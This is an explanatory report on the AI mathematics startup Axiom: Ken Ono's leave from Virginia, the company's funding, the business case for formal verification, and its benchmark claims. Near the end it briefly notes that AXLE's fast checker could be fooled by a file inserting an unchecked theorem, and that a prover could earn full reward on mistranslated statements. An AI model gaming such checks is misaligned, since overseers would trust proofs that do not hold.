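Hong and Menlo Ventures, one of the company's main investors, have given more accurate versions. In the Thought Economics interview, Hong says that members of the discovery team "have previously disproved a 30-year-old conjecture", which is true, though it leaves out their co-authors. Menlo writes that Charton joined Axiom after obtaining both results at Meta, but it still says that he "solved" the older problem and that he used large language models. The models were much smaller transformers, which the researchers trained from scratch on graphs and equations. The one in the triangle example had only two layers.

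These results are good evidence of Charton's ability and explain why Hong wanted to hire him, but they provide little evidence about AxiomProver, which did not exist at the time. Neither result involved Lean, and Charton did not coauthor the February papers. Axiom's blog also mentions later uses of PatternBoost in particle physics and string theory, but dates them only as "since then", so some of that work may also predate the company.

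## Ken Ono's leave from the University of Virginia

Ken Ono, like Charton, did his best-known work before joining Axiom. He is on leave from the University of Virginia, where he holds an endowed chair, a senior professorship supported by a donor's gift. Several reports say simply that he left the university, but he did not resign.

### A career in universities

Ono's father was a Japanese mathematician who came to the United States after the Second World War, and his parents decided early that Ono would be a mathematician. He hated the idea and dropped out of high school. In April 1984, while Ono was planning to run away from home, his father received a letter from the widow of Srinivasa Ramanujan, thanking him for contributing to a statue of her husband. Ramanujan was a self-taught Indian mathematician who failed out of college twice and died at 32, leaving notebooks full of formulas. According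 to YesPress' *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine*, Ono's father, who never cried, wept over the letter. It later hung in Ono's office at Virginia. Ono got into the University of Chicago without a high-school diploma and graduated with a 2.7 grade average, as he told Hoo You Know, a careers newsletter. He earned his doctorate at UCLA in 1993.

Much of Ono's research builds on Ramanujan's observations. A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum, so 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The number 9 has 30 partitions and 14 has 135. Ramanujan saw that the count is a multiple of 5 for every number ending in 4 or 9, and he found similar patterns for 7 and 11. For decades mathematicians knew of few others. In 2000 Ono proved that every prime number from 5 upwards has infinitely many such patterns. He also played a major part in proving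 the umbral moonshine conjecture, which connects number theory with ideas from string theory.

Ono taught at Penn State, Wisconsin and Emory before moving to Virginia in 2019. He has held the Marvin Rosenblum professorship there since 2022. According to his CV, he was vice president of the American Mathematical Society, the main professional body for US research mathematicians, from 2018 to 2021. Profiles often mention this position without its dates, but he no longer held it when he joined Axiom.

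Ono has run summer research programmes for undergraduates since 1998, and more than 300 students have taken part. Ten of them, including Hong, won the Morgan Prize, which normally goes to one student a year.

### The meeting in Berkeley

Ono used to begin many of his talks with a joke about the excitement over AI: "My name is Ken Ono, and I am NI. Naturally intelligent." *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia To Work For AI*, an article on the swimming news site SwimSwam, repeats the line from a Wall Street Journal feature and traces his change of view to a meeting in Berkeley, California, in May 2025. SwimSwam follows Ono because he analyses the strokes of Virginia's swimmers.

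Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, held the meeting to finish FrontierMath, its collection of hard mathematics problems for testing them. The top tier was to have 50 research-level problems. Thirty mathematicians spent a weekend trying to write problems that they could solve but o4-mini, then a new OpenAI model, could not.

Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* calls the gathering "clandestine". Participants in the project signed a non-disclosure agreement and communicated only through the messaging app Signal, so that no model could pick up the problems from their e-mail. But Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, objects that Epoch had advertised the event on social media and that the agreement covered only the problems. The meeting was invitation-only but hardly secret. Epoch paid each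 participant $1,500 plus travel, and $7,500 for each of their problems that the model failed to solve. Ono, who had freelanced for Epoch since 2024, was one of the leaders and judges.

On the Saturday evening, Ono gave the model what he describes as an open question in number theory, suitable for a doctoral student. It spent about two minutes on the related literature and then tried a simpler version of the question. After ten minutes in all, it produced a correct answer, with a note that no citation was necessary "because the mystery number was computed by me!" Ono alerted the other participants early the next morning. He told Scientific American that he had never seen such reasoning in a model, and described it as "what a scientist does" and "frightening."

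The question was probably not open in the usual sense. Epoch's rules, which Asok reprints, required a definite answer that a computer could check, so Ono presumably already knew the answer, even if nobody had published it. Participants who read the model's displayed reasoning sometimes found that it had reached the right number by solving a much simpler related problem, for which a student would get a failing grade. In geometry and topology, participants found that the models could not draw and manipulate even simple diagrams of knots.

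Ono's account could still be right, since he watched the model's reasoning as it appeared, in a field he knows as well as almost anyone. But his field has a large literature for a model to search, and participants in other fields had less reason to be frightened. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems the model could not solve.

### What he said then and later

Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?* is an interview with Ono filmed at the meeting. He says the participants have been working for five or six hours, so it probably dates from the Saturday, before the model solved his problem. He is cheerful and expects his colleagues to go home thinking of AI as a "copilot". He says mathematicians will never be obsolete because an AI "doesn't know how to generate good questions".

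He also says he already uses AI in his research, to fill gaps in his reading and to look for patterns. His example is a 2024 paper that gives infinitely many formulas, built from partitions, for identifying prime numbers. The first hints came from computers, and Ono and his co-authors proved that the formulas work. He seems to mean computer experiments in general here, since he credits ChatGPT only with helping him keep up with the literature.

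A year later, he told Physics Today that before the meeting he had been "very skeptical" that AI could be useful for research. This is hard to reconcile with the filmed interview unless he meant that he doubted language models could do any of the reasoning. The popular story of a sceptic who changed his mind in one weekend is too simple. He already had experience with AI through his work for Epoch, and as an adviser to Virginia's provost he had spent more than two years helping the university prepare for it.

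Ono told New Scientist that after the meeting he grieved for his "scientific identity", and he told Physics Today that he was depressed through June and July. The model had read all his papers, and he thought his next one would depend largely on ideas he had been thinking about for the past 30 years. He took some comfort from the last 3–5% of the effort in proving a theorem, which needs an elegant new argument or a difficult calculation that a model can't look up. But he wondered whether his career had been reduced to finding problems where he could contribute only that last part.

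Ono cheered up when he estimated how mathematicians spend their effort. He thought that finding the solution takes 90% of the mental work but fills only about a third of a paper. The other two-thirds frames or restates what people already know, and he thought AI could write much of that while he checked the results. By his figures, though, this would save only about a tenth of the mental work. It may save a much larger share of the hours, which is perhaps what he meant by calling it "a large part of the heavy lift". His argument also assumes that AI will do only the routine part.

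By December 2025 Ono was spending an hour or two a day testing ideas on the models, sometimes on his phone when he couldn't sleep. By the time of the YesPress interview he had given up competing with them. He compared the contest to Usain Bolt running a mile against a motorcycle, and said that people who aim to stay ahead of AI will lose.

### Leave or departure

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The math legend who just left academia* reproduces the headline and a short passage of the Wall Street Journal's article. SwimSwam uses "taking leave" in its headline but "leaving his tenured position" in its text. In his Facebook announcement, which Linh quotes, Ono wrote that he and his wife were taking leave and that "This isn't a goodbye to UVA, just a new chapter." But he has also described the move loosely, telling Hoo You Know, "In 2025, I left UVA".

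On his university web page, Ono describes himself as "on leave as the Marvin Rosenblum Professor of Mathematics", and his CV lists the chair as a current post. The only Virginia job the CV shows ending around the time of his move to Axiom is his role as adviser to the provost, which ended in January 2026.

A professor on leave remains a member of the faculty. *HRM-038*, the University of Virginia's faculty leave policy, defines unpaid leave as an approved absence of up to two consecutive years. A longer absence requires exceptional circumstances and written approval from the president or an executive vice president. Ono's leave is probably unpaid, because Axiom pays him a salary similar to his old one and his college normally gives no pay for such leaves. Two types of leave could fit his case. The *Arts and Sciences Policy on Faculty Leaves* (2024), which covers his department, sets a limit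 of two semesters.

| | Educational leave without pay | Personal leave without pay |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning or experience that will help the professor contribute to the university | The professor's own reasons |
| Usual limit | One or two semesters | Two years |
| University's retirement contributions | Normally continue | Stop |
| Health insurance | Professor pays the full cost | Professor pays the full cost, for the first 12 months only |

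The published accounts don't specify which type of leave Ono has. If he took educational leave from the start of the spring semester of 2026, it would end after two semesters, at the end of that year. Personal leave could last until about the end of 2027. After that he would have to return, resign or ask for an exception.

Ono has stopped teaching classes during his leave. He still supervises research and students at Virginia remotely, and in spring 2026 he offered virtual office hours on request. He also planned to keep working with the swimming team's head of data analysis. His status does not seem to have changed since. *Openai Math jolts Berkeley as Ken Ono warns students* (Cole, 2026) still describes him in October 2026 as having taken a leave of absence.

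"Left academia" fairly describes how Ono spends his days, but he is on leave from the University of Virginia and is still employed there. He may or may not return, since a leave can become permanent and his announcement gave no return date.

### Twenty more papers

Ono described his choice to Physics Today as a question of how to serve science. He could write 20 more papers that only people in his field would read, or he could help develop AI. He already had more than 240 papers, so another 20 would not have added much, but better tools might change how every mathematician works. He told The Wall Street Journal that a pure mathematician rarely gets to take part in "transforming how the world actually works".

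Ono also feared cuts in federal research funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had supported his work continuously since 1995. The two current NSF grants on his CV, about $276,000 for research and $416,000 for the summer programme, both end in 2026.

The comparison with 20 papers leaves out much of the job he stepped away from. When Ono arrived at Virginia, he told A&S Magazine (2019) that he didn't want his papers to define him: "A professor is supposed to be much more than that." On that view, the loss to weigh against Axiom is the students he would have taught, and his record of ten Morgan Prize winners suggests that he would be hardest to replace as a teacher. He can supervise a doctoral student by video call, but running a summer programme that way is much harder.

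Money does not seem to have been the main reason. Ono had several offers in Silicon Valley and took the one from his former student, for about the same salary as before. Physics Today first reported that he said he had no equity in Axiom, but corrected the article two days later, after he clarified that he has shares. He hasn't said how many. At the magazine's reported valuation of $1.6 billion, a 0.1% stake would be worth $1.6 million on paper. Ono is an expert, but his part-ownership is a reason to treat his opinion of Axiom's tools with some caution.

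### What he does at Axiom

Ono's main contribution is his judgement about problems. According to Linh, he designs representative problems that require a deep understanding of new mathematical principles to solve, and sets benchmarks for Axiom's system. He did similar work for Epoch, but he now works for people who want the system to solve the problems.

He also writes internal papers for the engineers, including three in one week in April 2026, and he says he spends much of his time thinking about how practices that work for mathematicians might become code. Published proofs leave out much of what an experienced researcher knows, such as when to try a simpler case first or give up on an approach. A model that learns from published proofs would miss this knowledge, which may be why Axiom wants someone to write it down. Ono also brings in outside problems, including the one that Dawei Chen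 described to him at a conference.

When he explains the company's work to other scientists, Ono compares a large language model to a librarian who has read everything but still makes mistakes, and a proof checker to a mathematics teacher who marks the work. He says he doesn't want to remove people from judging proofs, but he wants the checker to give "absolute confidence" that a statement is correct. That is too strong, because somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original. Axiom also makes tools that search for patterns too faint for people to see. In March 2026 it released one called Axplorer for researchers with mathematical data.

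### Mathematicians who join companies

"If I'm the first, so be it," Ono told The Wall Street Journal. "I will not be the last." Another mathematician followed in July 2026, when Jacob Tsimerman received the Fields Medal, mathematics' closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and announced at the ceremony that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) reports that the announcement shocked many of his colleagues.

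Some people called Ono's move a loss to academic mathematics. He replied on LinkedIn that he expected to spend "even more time doing mathematics" at Axiom. That may well be true, since he has no classes to teach. But his reply only addresses concerns about his research, and the loss is mainly to students and colleagues.

Another objection is that mathematicians lend companies their reputations. Asok points out that firms use mathematical ability to distinguish their models from one another, so even a vague remark by a mathematician that AI is good at mathematics can serve as advertising. It may also help a company avoid scrutiny from lawmakers. For example, Epoch was paying Ono when he told Scientific American, in comments on the Berkeley meeting, that colleagues thought the models were "approaching mathematical genius". The magazine disclosed the payment and also reported his concern that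 people might trust the model's results too much.

By the autumn of 2026, the complaints had become angrier. In *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics*, Abbes and Miller (2026) compare the arrival of AI-generated proofs to occupation by a foreign power that extracts value from the country and sends it home. They ask whether mathematicians must accept being "mere advisers" to language models and the companies that own them. That phrase is uncomfortably close to Ono's job description, although he chose the job and shares in the proceeds.

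The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects to a Caltech event at which participants would try to solve open problems by prompting language models, with $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. It argues that mathematicians keep a field healthy by explaining their methods, training students and not taking a result from someone who has nearly proved it, whereas companies announce a theorem, take the prestige and leave others to check and explain it without pay. Axiom's formal proofs address part of this complaint by sparing volunteers most of the checking, but the proofs still need to be explained. Bryna Kra helped organize the Leiden Declaration, a call for responsible use of AI that more than 3,000 mathematicians have signed. She told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands does not become part of the literature.

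Ono has answered the charge of extraction only as it concerns his own writing. He posts his papers freely and doesn't mind when companies train models on them, but he thinks they should pay for his commercial books, one of which is part of a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic. He agrees that simply asking AI for answers would erode researchers' skills, and he doesn't admire scientists who use it to publish three times as many papers. He would rather they used it to explore beyond their own specialities. One sleepless night he asked a language model who at Stanford combined mathematics with neuroscience. An hour later he was reading about brain cells that help with navigation and form a hexagonal lattice, a kind of structure he had studied for years in number theory.

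The hardest worry to answer is that the profession may not survive. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto has described a future in which human expertise in mathematics is "totally lost", though he thinks it unlikely. Ono said in Berkeley in May 2025 that mathematicians would never be obsolete, and he told Physics Today in April 2026 that AI was not the end of mathematics. In September 2026 he spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the field's most famous problems. According to a short article by Cole, which gives no source for its quotations, he warned them that they might be entering "a profession that might not even exist" and told them, "You need to brace." The audience was angry, and questions extended the talk more than two hours past its allotted 50 minutes.

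## The money raised and the business case made to investors

Axiom has raised $264 million. Its investors want the company to sell proofs that software and chip designs work as intended, and don't expect to earn their money back from mathematicians. Only $64 million of this was publicly known when Axiom announced its four results in February 2026.

### The rounds

In June 2025 The Information reported that Hong wanted $50 million at a valuation of $300 million to $500 million. She raised more than $50 million, but at the bottom of that valuation range.

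| | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Public in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks, June 2025 | $50 million sought | $300–500 million | B Capital, still negotiating | Yes |
| Seed round, reported October 2025 | $64 million | $300 million | B Capital | Yes |
| Series A, announced 12 March 2026 | $200 million | $1.6 billion | Menlo Ventures | No |

Greycroft, Madrona and Menlo Ventures also invested in the seed round, according to SiliconANGLE. Menlo already owned part of Axiom when it led the Series A, and one of its partners, Matt Kraning, then joined the board. A high price raises the paper value of an existing shareholder's stake, though Menlo also had to pay that price for its new shares. Chowdhry, in *Axiom*, lists Toyota Ventures and Triatomic Capital among the other investors. Axiom does not seem to have announced another round since. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs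 land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) still gave the March figures at the end of May.

Websites that compile data on start-ups are unreliable on Axiom's funding. NeuronFeed's *Axiom Math* lists a total of $464 million but gives $264 million in the accompanying text, probably because the higher figure counts the Series A twice. Sacra's *Axiom Math* reports that Menlo led a round of more than $100 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in February 2026, which may be based on an early report of the Series A. If so, Axiom was negotiating with investors while it was announcing the four results. That is likely anyway, because a round of this size usually takes weeks to arrange. The negotiations would have given the company a commercial reason to publicize the results when it did, but they don't affect whether the proofs are correct.

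### What $1.6 billion means

A valuation is the price per share in the latest sale multiplied by the total number of shares, not the amount of money the company has. Menlo Ventures describes the $1.6 billion valuation as post-money, which means it includes the new $200 million. The Series A investors bought 200/1,600, or 12.5%, of the company, and the existing shares were valued at $1.4 billion.

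The share sold in the seed round is harder to work out because SiliconANGLE doesn't say whether the $300 million valuation includes the $64 million raised. The investors bought about 21% of the company (64/300) if it does, and about 18% (64/364) if it doesn't.

Sacra calls the change between the rounds a fivefold increase. That overstates the gain, because the later figure includes cash that the new investors had just put in. The existing shares were worth $300 million or $364 million after the seed round and $1.4 billion before the Series A, which is 4.7 or 3.8 times as much. The price of each share rose by less if Axiom issued more shares to employees in between. By this arithmetic, the seed investors' $64 million had grown to roughly $250 million to $300 million in well under a year. But they can't easily sell, and investors in such rounds usually get preferred shares, which are repaid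 first if the company does badly. The ordinary shares that employees usually get are therefore worth less than the headline price.

Axiom had more than 30 employees at the time, so its valuation came to around $50 million per employee. Investors had no sales figures to go on, so they were probably guided partly by the valuation of its nearest rival, Harmonic, which had reached $1.45 billion in January, according to Axios.

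### Who would pay for certainty

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware is correct. Menlo concedes that the existing market for it is small. It puts annual sales in the low billions of dollars and names NASA and Amazon's cloud business as typical users. The work required people with doctorates and about 20 lines of proof for every line of code. Menlo is betting that AI will make proofs cheap, and that Axiom could then get the first chance to generate every line of AI-written code "that has any consequence".

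Chip design is the best case for the existing market, because a manufacturer can't repair a faulty circuit with a software update. In Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, an interview by one of her investors, Hong says that checking a chip takes three to four times as much time and three to four times as many people as designing it. Chip companies already use automatic checkers, but these can fail to finish when a circuit has too many possible states. A 32-bit counter, for example, can hold about 4.3 billion values. Engineers sometimes shrink the counter so that the checker can finish, which leaves some doubt about the full-sized circuit. A proof in Lean can instead show that a property holds at the start and that every step preserves it, which covers all the values at once.

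Hong says that AxiomProver verified a circuit, a small part of a chip, that a standard checker could not. The proof took hundreds of lines of Lean, while most of the contest problems the system had solved took thousands, so the mathematics in a commercially useful proof may be fairly easy. This is encouraging for Axiom, but it is one unpublished example, and Hong refers to "potential customers" in the field.

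Sacra names quantitative finance, where firms trade using mathematical models, as the market investors had in mind. A proof could show that a trading program never exceeds its risk limits, but not that the model behind the program predicts prices, which is what such firms most want to know. Menlo's post on the Series A doesn't mention trading firms. Hardware and software verification had been part of the pitch since at least November 2025, when Hong discussed it with TWIML AI. It was also the main commercial topic of *The $64M Bet on an AI That Has to Be Right*, a podcast from 5 February (Biewald, 2026).

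Some buyers clearly pay for certainty, but it is less clear whether many more would. A company that makes a shopping app can fix most bugs the day after customers complain, and it may not want a proof even at a low price. Demand is more likely to grow for blockchain software, which often controls money directly and can be hard to change after release. Hong says she was surprised by how many people use Axiom's free tools on blockchain software.

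### Code that nobody has checked

Menlo's other main premise is that AI will soon write nearly all software and that "None of the code is verified." If "verified" means mathematically proved, the second claim is close to true, but the same goes for software written by people, which companies have tested, reviewed and sold for decades. The better argument for verification is the quantity of code that needs review. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that code from language models often contains bugs and that the human review needed to find them can become the bottleneck. Proof checking is automated, so it could take over some of that work.

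Menlo also says that the next generation of models won't fix the problem, because language models are statistical and produce plausible outputs with no guarantee. Menlo is right that there is no guarantee, but a buyer will weigh the cost of the remaining errors against the cost of removing them. Better models would make fewer errors, which would make a proof less valuable for ordinary software, but they would also make proofs cheaper to produce. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

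The post's claim that Axiom's "Verified AI" cannot hallucinate is too strong. A few lines earlier, the post explains that the checker catches flawed proofs the system produces. AxiomProver makes mistakes like any other model, but Axiom has a reliable way to reject most of them.

SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) repeats much of Menlo's case and quotes one outside analyst, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research. Mueller thinks Axiom's approach is right and the challenge is to scale it.

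### What a proof about code covers

Proving that a program is correct first requires a specification, a formal statement of which inputs the program must handle and what must be true of its output. Ye and colleagues give the example of a program that removes one item from a list. Removing the item at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], counting from 0, should leave [1, 2, 4, 5]. Their specification assumes that the position exists and requires the new list to be one item shorter, with the items before the gap unchanged and the items after it shifted one place toward the front.

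A proof that the program meets this specification covers every list and every valid position, which no amount of testing could do. But if the programmer forgets the requirement about later items, an incorrect program that returns [1, 2, 4, 4] could also be proved to meet the specification. This is the problem of faithful statements again, and it is often worse for software, because a conjecture may fit on one line, but what a bank's customers want takes much longer to write down.

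A more realistic case comes from Lean's talk slides. A general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original, as long as the size limit is large enough. This is an impressive result, though Axiom had no part in it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller, since a pair of programs that simply copied their input would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor did not make, which matter a great deal for security. And it applies to the new Lean program, while most computers still run the C version.

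Specifications also tend to omit speed. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using a system for writing verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. (They work at Axiomatic AI in Boston, a different company from Axiom.) They had an AI write programs with proofs for programming-contest problems, then ran the verified programs on the contests' original tests.

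- Of 75 verified programs for easy problems, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory.
- Of 52 for medium problems, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory.

70% of the verified programs failed the tests, mainly because the specifications didn't require efficiency. None of the failures was a wrong answer, so the proofs worked as intended. Part of the slowness came from converting Dafny into Python. A customer could add a speed requirement to the specification, though that would make the proof harder.

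Menlo warns that AI-written code may create "attack surfaces no one anticipated" and says that Axiom eliminates this risk. In general, a proof can't do that, because somebody has to anticipate a type of attack before writing a specification that rules it out. The claim is fairer for common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which one can define once and exclude from every program. Hong is more realistic than her investor, saying in Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, "Humans are bad at specifying everything we want."

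Existing code also presents a practical obstacle, because one usually has to translate it into Lean before proving anything about it. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes doing this for programs in Rust, a language popular for security-critical software. The translation tools handled only part of Rust, and initially they could not run in one project because they required different versions of Lean. The firm expects the gaps to close quickly. Code that an AI writes in Lean from the start would not need translation, but the customer would have to be willing to run Lean programs.

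### From a mathematics contest to a 98.93% score

Axiom trains its system on mathematics but hopes to sell code verification, so investors needed a reason to think that the skill carries over. Hong argues that mathematical problems are free, while data on commercial hardware and software is expensive and hard to get. If training on mathematics also improves performance on hardware and software, Axiom can enter several markets cheaply.

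Menlo's main evidence is Axiom's result on the Putnam, an annual contest for undergraduates in North America with 12 problems worth 10 points each. Menlo says that Axiom scored a perfect 12 out of 12 in December 2025, which only five people have done in 98 years. But according to Axiom's own record, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, AxiomProver had solved eight problems by the end of the contest and solved the other four over the following days. Eight problems are worth 80 points, and the best student that year scored 110. The comparison with human contestants is wrong because the five people with perfect scores had no extra days. Solving all 12 with proofs that Lean accepts was still a considerable achievement for such a young company.

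Menlo reports "early but striking signs" of transfer to software in a model with no training on computers "or even code". Lean proofs are code, so Menlo presumably means that the model had seen no ordinary programs. Madrona's *Axiom Math and the Founders Who Work at the Frontier*, published the same day, says that AxiomProver's skills had carried over to code verification benchmarks, but gives no score.

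Hong gave the figure later, in Madrona's interview, saying that Axiom reached 98.93% on a Lean benchmark where two other provers, DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover, scored 11 or 12%. The automatic transcript garbles the benchmark's name, but Latent Space identifies it as Verina and gives the result as 187 out of 189, noting that Axiom had not officially published it. That fraction is 98.94%, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

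The example of removing an item from a list comes from Verina, the benchmark that Ye and colleagues built. It has 189 small tasks, taken partly from existing collections of beginners' exercises and partly from students' homework in a program verification course. The median program is nine lines long and the longest is 38. A model can write the code, write the specification, or prove that the code meets the specification. Axiom's score is for the proofs, which were very hard for general models in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini proved 3.6% on its first try and 22.2% when it could revise its work 64 times using Lean's error messages. The later, published version of *VERINA* gives 4.9% for o3, another OpenAI model.

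The score shows a large improvement over early 2025, but Hong's comparison leaves out the closest competitor, Harmonic's system Aristotle. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) announced Aristotle's result on 3 December 2025, months before the interview. The details in Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code, Achieving New State-of-the-Art* also make Axiom's score harder to interpret. Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements and showed that another 23 were false, because the benchmark's own program did not meet its specification.

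One of the false ones concerns a program that picks the most frequent numbers in a list. In the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4], 4 and 1 each occur twice. The specification required tied numbers to appear in the order in which they first occur, and the program didn't always do that. Harmonic calls this a fault in the specification. The disproof shows only that the program doesn't meet the specification, and a person has to decide which one to change.

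If 23 statements were false, at most 166 of the 189 had proofs, so nobody could have proved 187. There are at least three possible explanations. Axiom may have used a corrected version of the benchmark, it may have counted disproofs as successes, as Harmonic did, or its system may have written new programs that met the specifications. Latent Space's description of the task mentions generating code as well as proofs, which slightly supports the third explanation. Axiom has good reason to publish the details, because the three explanations would mean quite different things to a customer.

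Verina no longer separates the best systems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) reports that the company's prover scored 100% in May 2026, compared with 96.8% for Harmonic, and says that the benchmark's creators confirmed the result. It leaves Axiom out of the comparison. The same post gives scores on VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 tasks from real-world software, where Logical Intelligence solved 94%, Harmonic 69% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, 65%. These tasks are closer to what Axiom proposes to sell. A good result on them would be much stronger evidence for the business case than a near-perfect score on Verina's nine-line programs, although Gemini's 65% raises the question of how long a specialist can stay ahead of the large laboratories.

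### Products, customers and revenue

Menlo said in March 2026 that the new money would pay for technical staff, more training and bringing "initial products to market". The tools Axiom has released so far are free. In September 2026, Axiom Math's *The mathematician's toolbox* listed only AXLE and Axplorer and showed no prices.

AXLE, the public checking service, came out on 5 March, a week before the Series A announcement. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tools. Besides checking proofs, the service can pull an unfinished step out of a long proof as a separate lemma, merge pieces from several attempts, repair common errors and look for counterexamples. An AI system can use these tools in a loop, splitting a problem up until each part is easy enough to solve. Hong says people use AXLE with whatever model they like, including models from Axiom's competitors.

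AXLE had handled more than 500 million requests by June. That total is a poor measure of outside demand because it includes Axiom's own work, and a single training step can send AXLE thousands of candidate proofs to check.

The proof checker in AXLE rejects proofs with gaps, unapproved axioms or an altered theorem. On 1,000 real requests, its typical time was about a tenth of that of SafeVerify, another strict checker, and about a hundredth of that of Comparator, which comes from Lean's developers. Xin and colleagues explain that AXLE is faster because it assumes every theorem in a file reached Lean's kernel in the normal way, while the slower tools check everything again. A file that uses Lean's programming features to insert an unchecked theorem could therefore get past the checker. AXLE's choice is sensible for training a model, or for a mathematician who trusts the source of a proof,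 but a bank or chip maker paying for certainty should ask for the slower check as well.

Axiom has also had to replace some of the people who built its tools. Alex Schneidman and Chris Cummins, two of the AXLE paper's six authors, had left by June for other AI companies, Thinking Machines Lab and Recursive Superintelligence.

Sacra says Axiom had no revenue when it raised the Series A. Sacra got the size of that round wrong, so it isn't a strong source, but the announcements from Axiom and its investors don't contradict the claim, and they include no paying customers or sales figures. A private company doesn't have to publish either, and Axiom may have unannounced trial contracts. With $200 million from one round and a few dozen employees, Axiom can probably afford to go without sales for some time, though training large models could use up the money much faster than salaries do.

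## The stated aim: a system that proposes and proves theorems

Axiom's investors hope to sell verified software, but its founding essays are almost entirely about mathematics. Axiom published two of them in the autumn of 2025. *Building The Reasoning Engine at Axiom* was online by 4 November, when TWIML AI listed it beside an interview with Hong, and Axiom dates *Attacking Hard Open Problems* to 23 November. In the first, the company promises machines that can "conjecture and prove infinite theorems with zero human involvement". In the second, it says it does not want to replace mathematicians and talks of "amplification". Both could be true if the machine works alone and people then use what it finds, though getting the machine to work alone is much harder than using its results.

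### The parts of an AI mathematician

In *What AI Is Missing for Real Reasoning?*, a Turing Post interview, Hong says the system Axiom calls an "AI mathematician" includes a prover, a knowledge base and a conjecturer. The knowledge base stores definitions, theorems and proofs, with links showing which results depend on which. The conjecturer proposes new statements, and the prover tries to prove or disprove them. Autoformalization connects the parts, because most existing mathematics is written in ordinary language. Hong told Thought Economics that autoformalization matters at least as much as proving.

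Axiom explains how the parts work together with a sea voyage, in which the knowledge base is the map, the conjecturer the ship and the prover an experienced captain. An old example of Euler's is easier to follow. Suppose the knowledge base contains the definition of a prime number. The conjecturer tries the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 for *n* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, gets 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61, and proposes that the result is always prime. The prover looks for a proof and also for a counterexample. At *n* = 40 it finds one, since 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 × 41, and it writes the refutation in Lean:

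```lean
theorem not_always_prime : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 40) (by norm_num)
```

The formal statement means that it is not true (`¬`) that the formula gives a prime for all (`∀`) natural numbers. The proof assumes the opposite, applies that assumption to 40, and uses a tactic called `norm_num` for the arithmetic. The kernel accepts the proof, and the refutation goes into the knowledge base.

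The conjecturer might now propose more generally that no polynomial with whole-number coefficients, apart from constants, gives a prime for every *n*. This time the statement is true. Suppose a polynomial gives a prime *p* at *n* = 0. Its values at *p*, 2*p*, 3*p* and so on are then all multiples of *p*, because the constant term is *p* and every other term contains *n*. If those values were all prime, they would all equal *p*, and only a constant polynomial can take the same value infinitely often. The theorem joins the knowledge base, and later proofs can cite it.

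Both results also become training data. The prover learns from the proofs that the kernel accepted, and the conjecturer uses the prover's record to choose harder or easier problems. A failed attempt is harder to learn from, because when the prover finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the statement may be false with a counterexample too large to find, or true but too hard for the prover. Hong told Turing Post that researchers are still working on how to tell which is the case.

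Axiom also wants to translate in the other direction, from Lean into ordinary language, and calls this "autoinformalization". The task is like recovering a programmer's idea from machine instructions, which compilers aren't expected to do. Axiom hopes this would let mathematicians learn from a lemma that a machine found while searching in Lean.

The company's discovery team works mostly outside Lean. Its PatternBoost and Lyapunov methods produce examples, which can refute a conjecture or suggest one. The team also trains several models, with slightly different parameters, on the same problem and compares how well they do. If a model does unexpectedly well, there may be a pattern nobody has noticed. Axiom says such experiments on elliptic curves, a central topic in number theory, point to an unknown relation between successive coefficients. A person still has to turn that hint into a precise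 conjecture.

The team's next project, as of November 2025, was "mathematical world models". One such model would learn many tasks about a single type of object, such as graphs. A shared encoder would turn each graph into a list of numbers, and separate components would use that list to answer different questions about the graph. Training the encoder on many tasks may teach it features that help with a harder task that has few examples. This is a sensible idea to test, but Axiom reported no results in the essay. The earlier essay uses the same phrase in a grander sense, describing mathematics as "reality's minimal simulation", and it is hard to say what experiment would test that.

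### A reward that cannot be fooled

Axiom argues that a model should need fewer examples and less computing power if it learns from the definite answers of Lean's kernel rather than from the opinions of people or other models. The company compares Lean to an assayer's test for gold, which gives a definite answer where experienced prospectors can only give an opinion. Latent Space adds that accepted proofs are safe to train on because errors can't slip into them and spread.

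The weak point is the formal statement. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past contest problems written in Lean, and fixed errors in the formal statements of 28 of them, or about 4%. Many research groups had already used the collection to compare their provers. A large set of new statements that an AI translated and nobody reviewed would probably have more errors, and a prover trained on it would get full reward for proving mistranslated statements.

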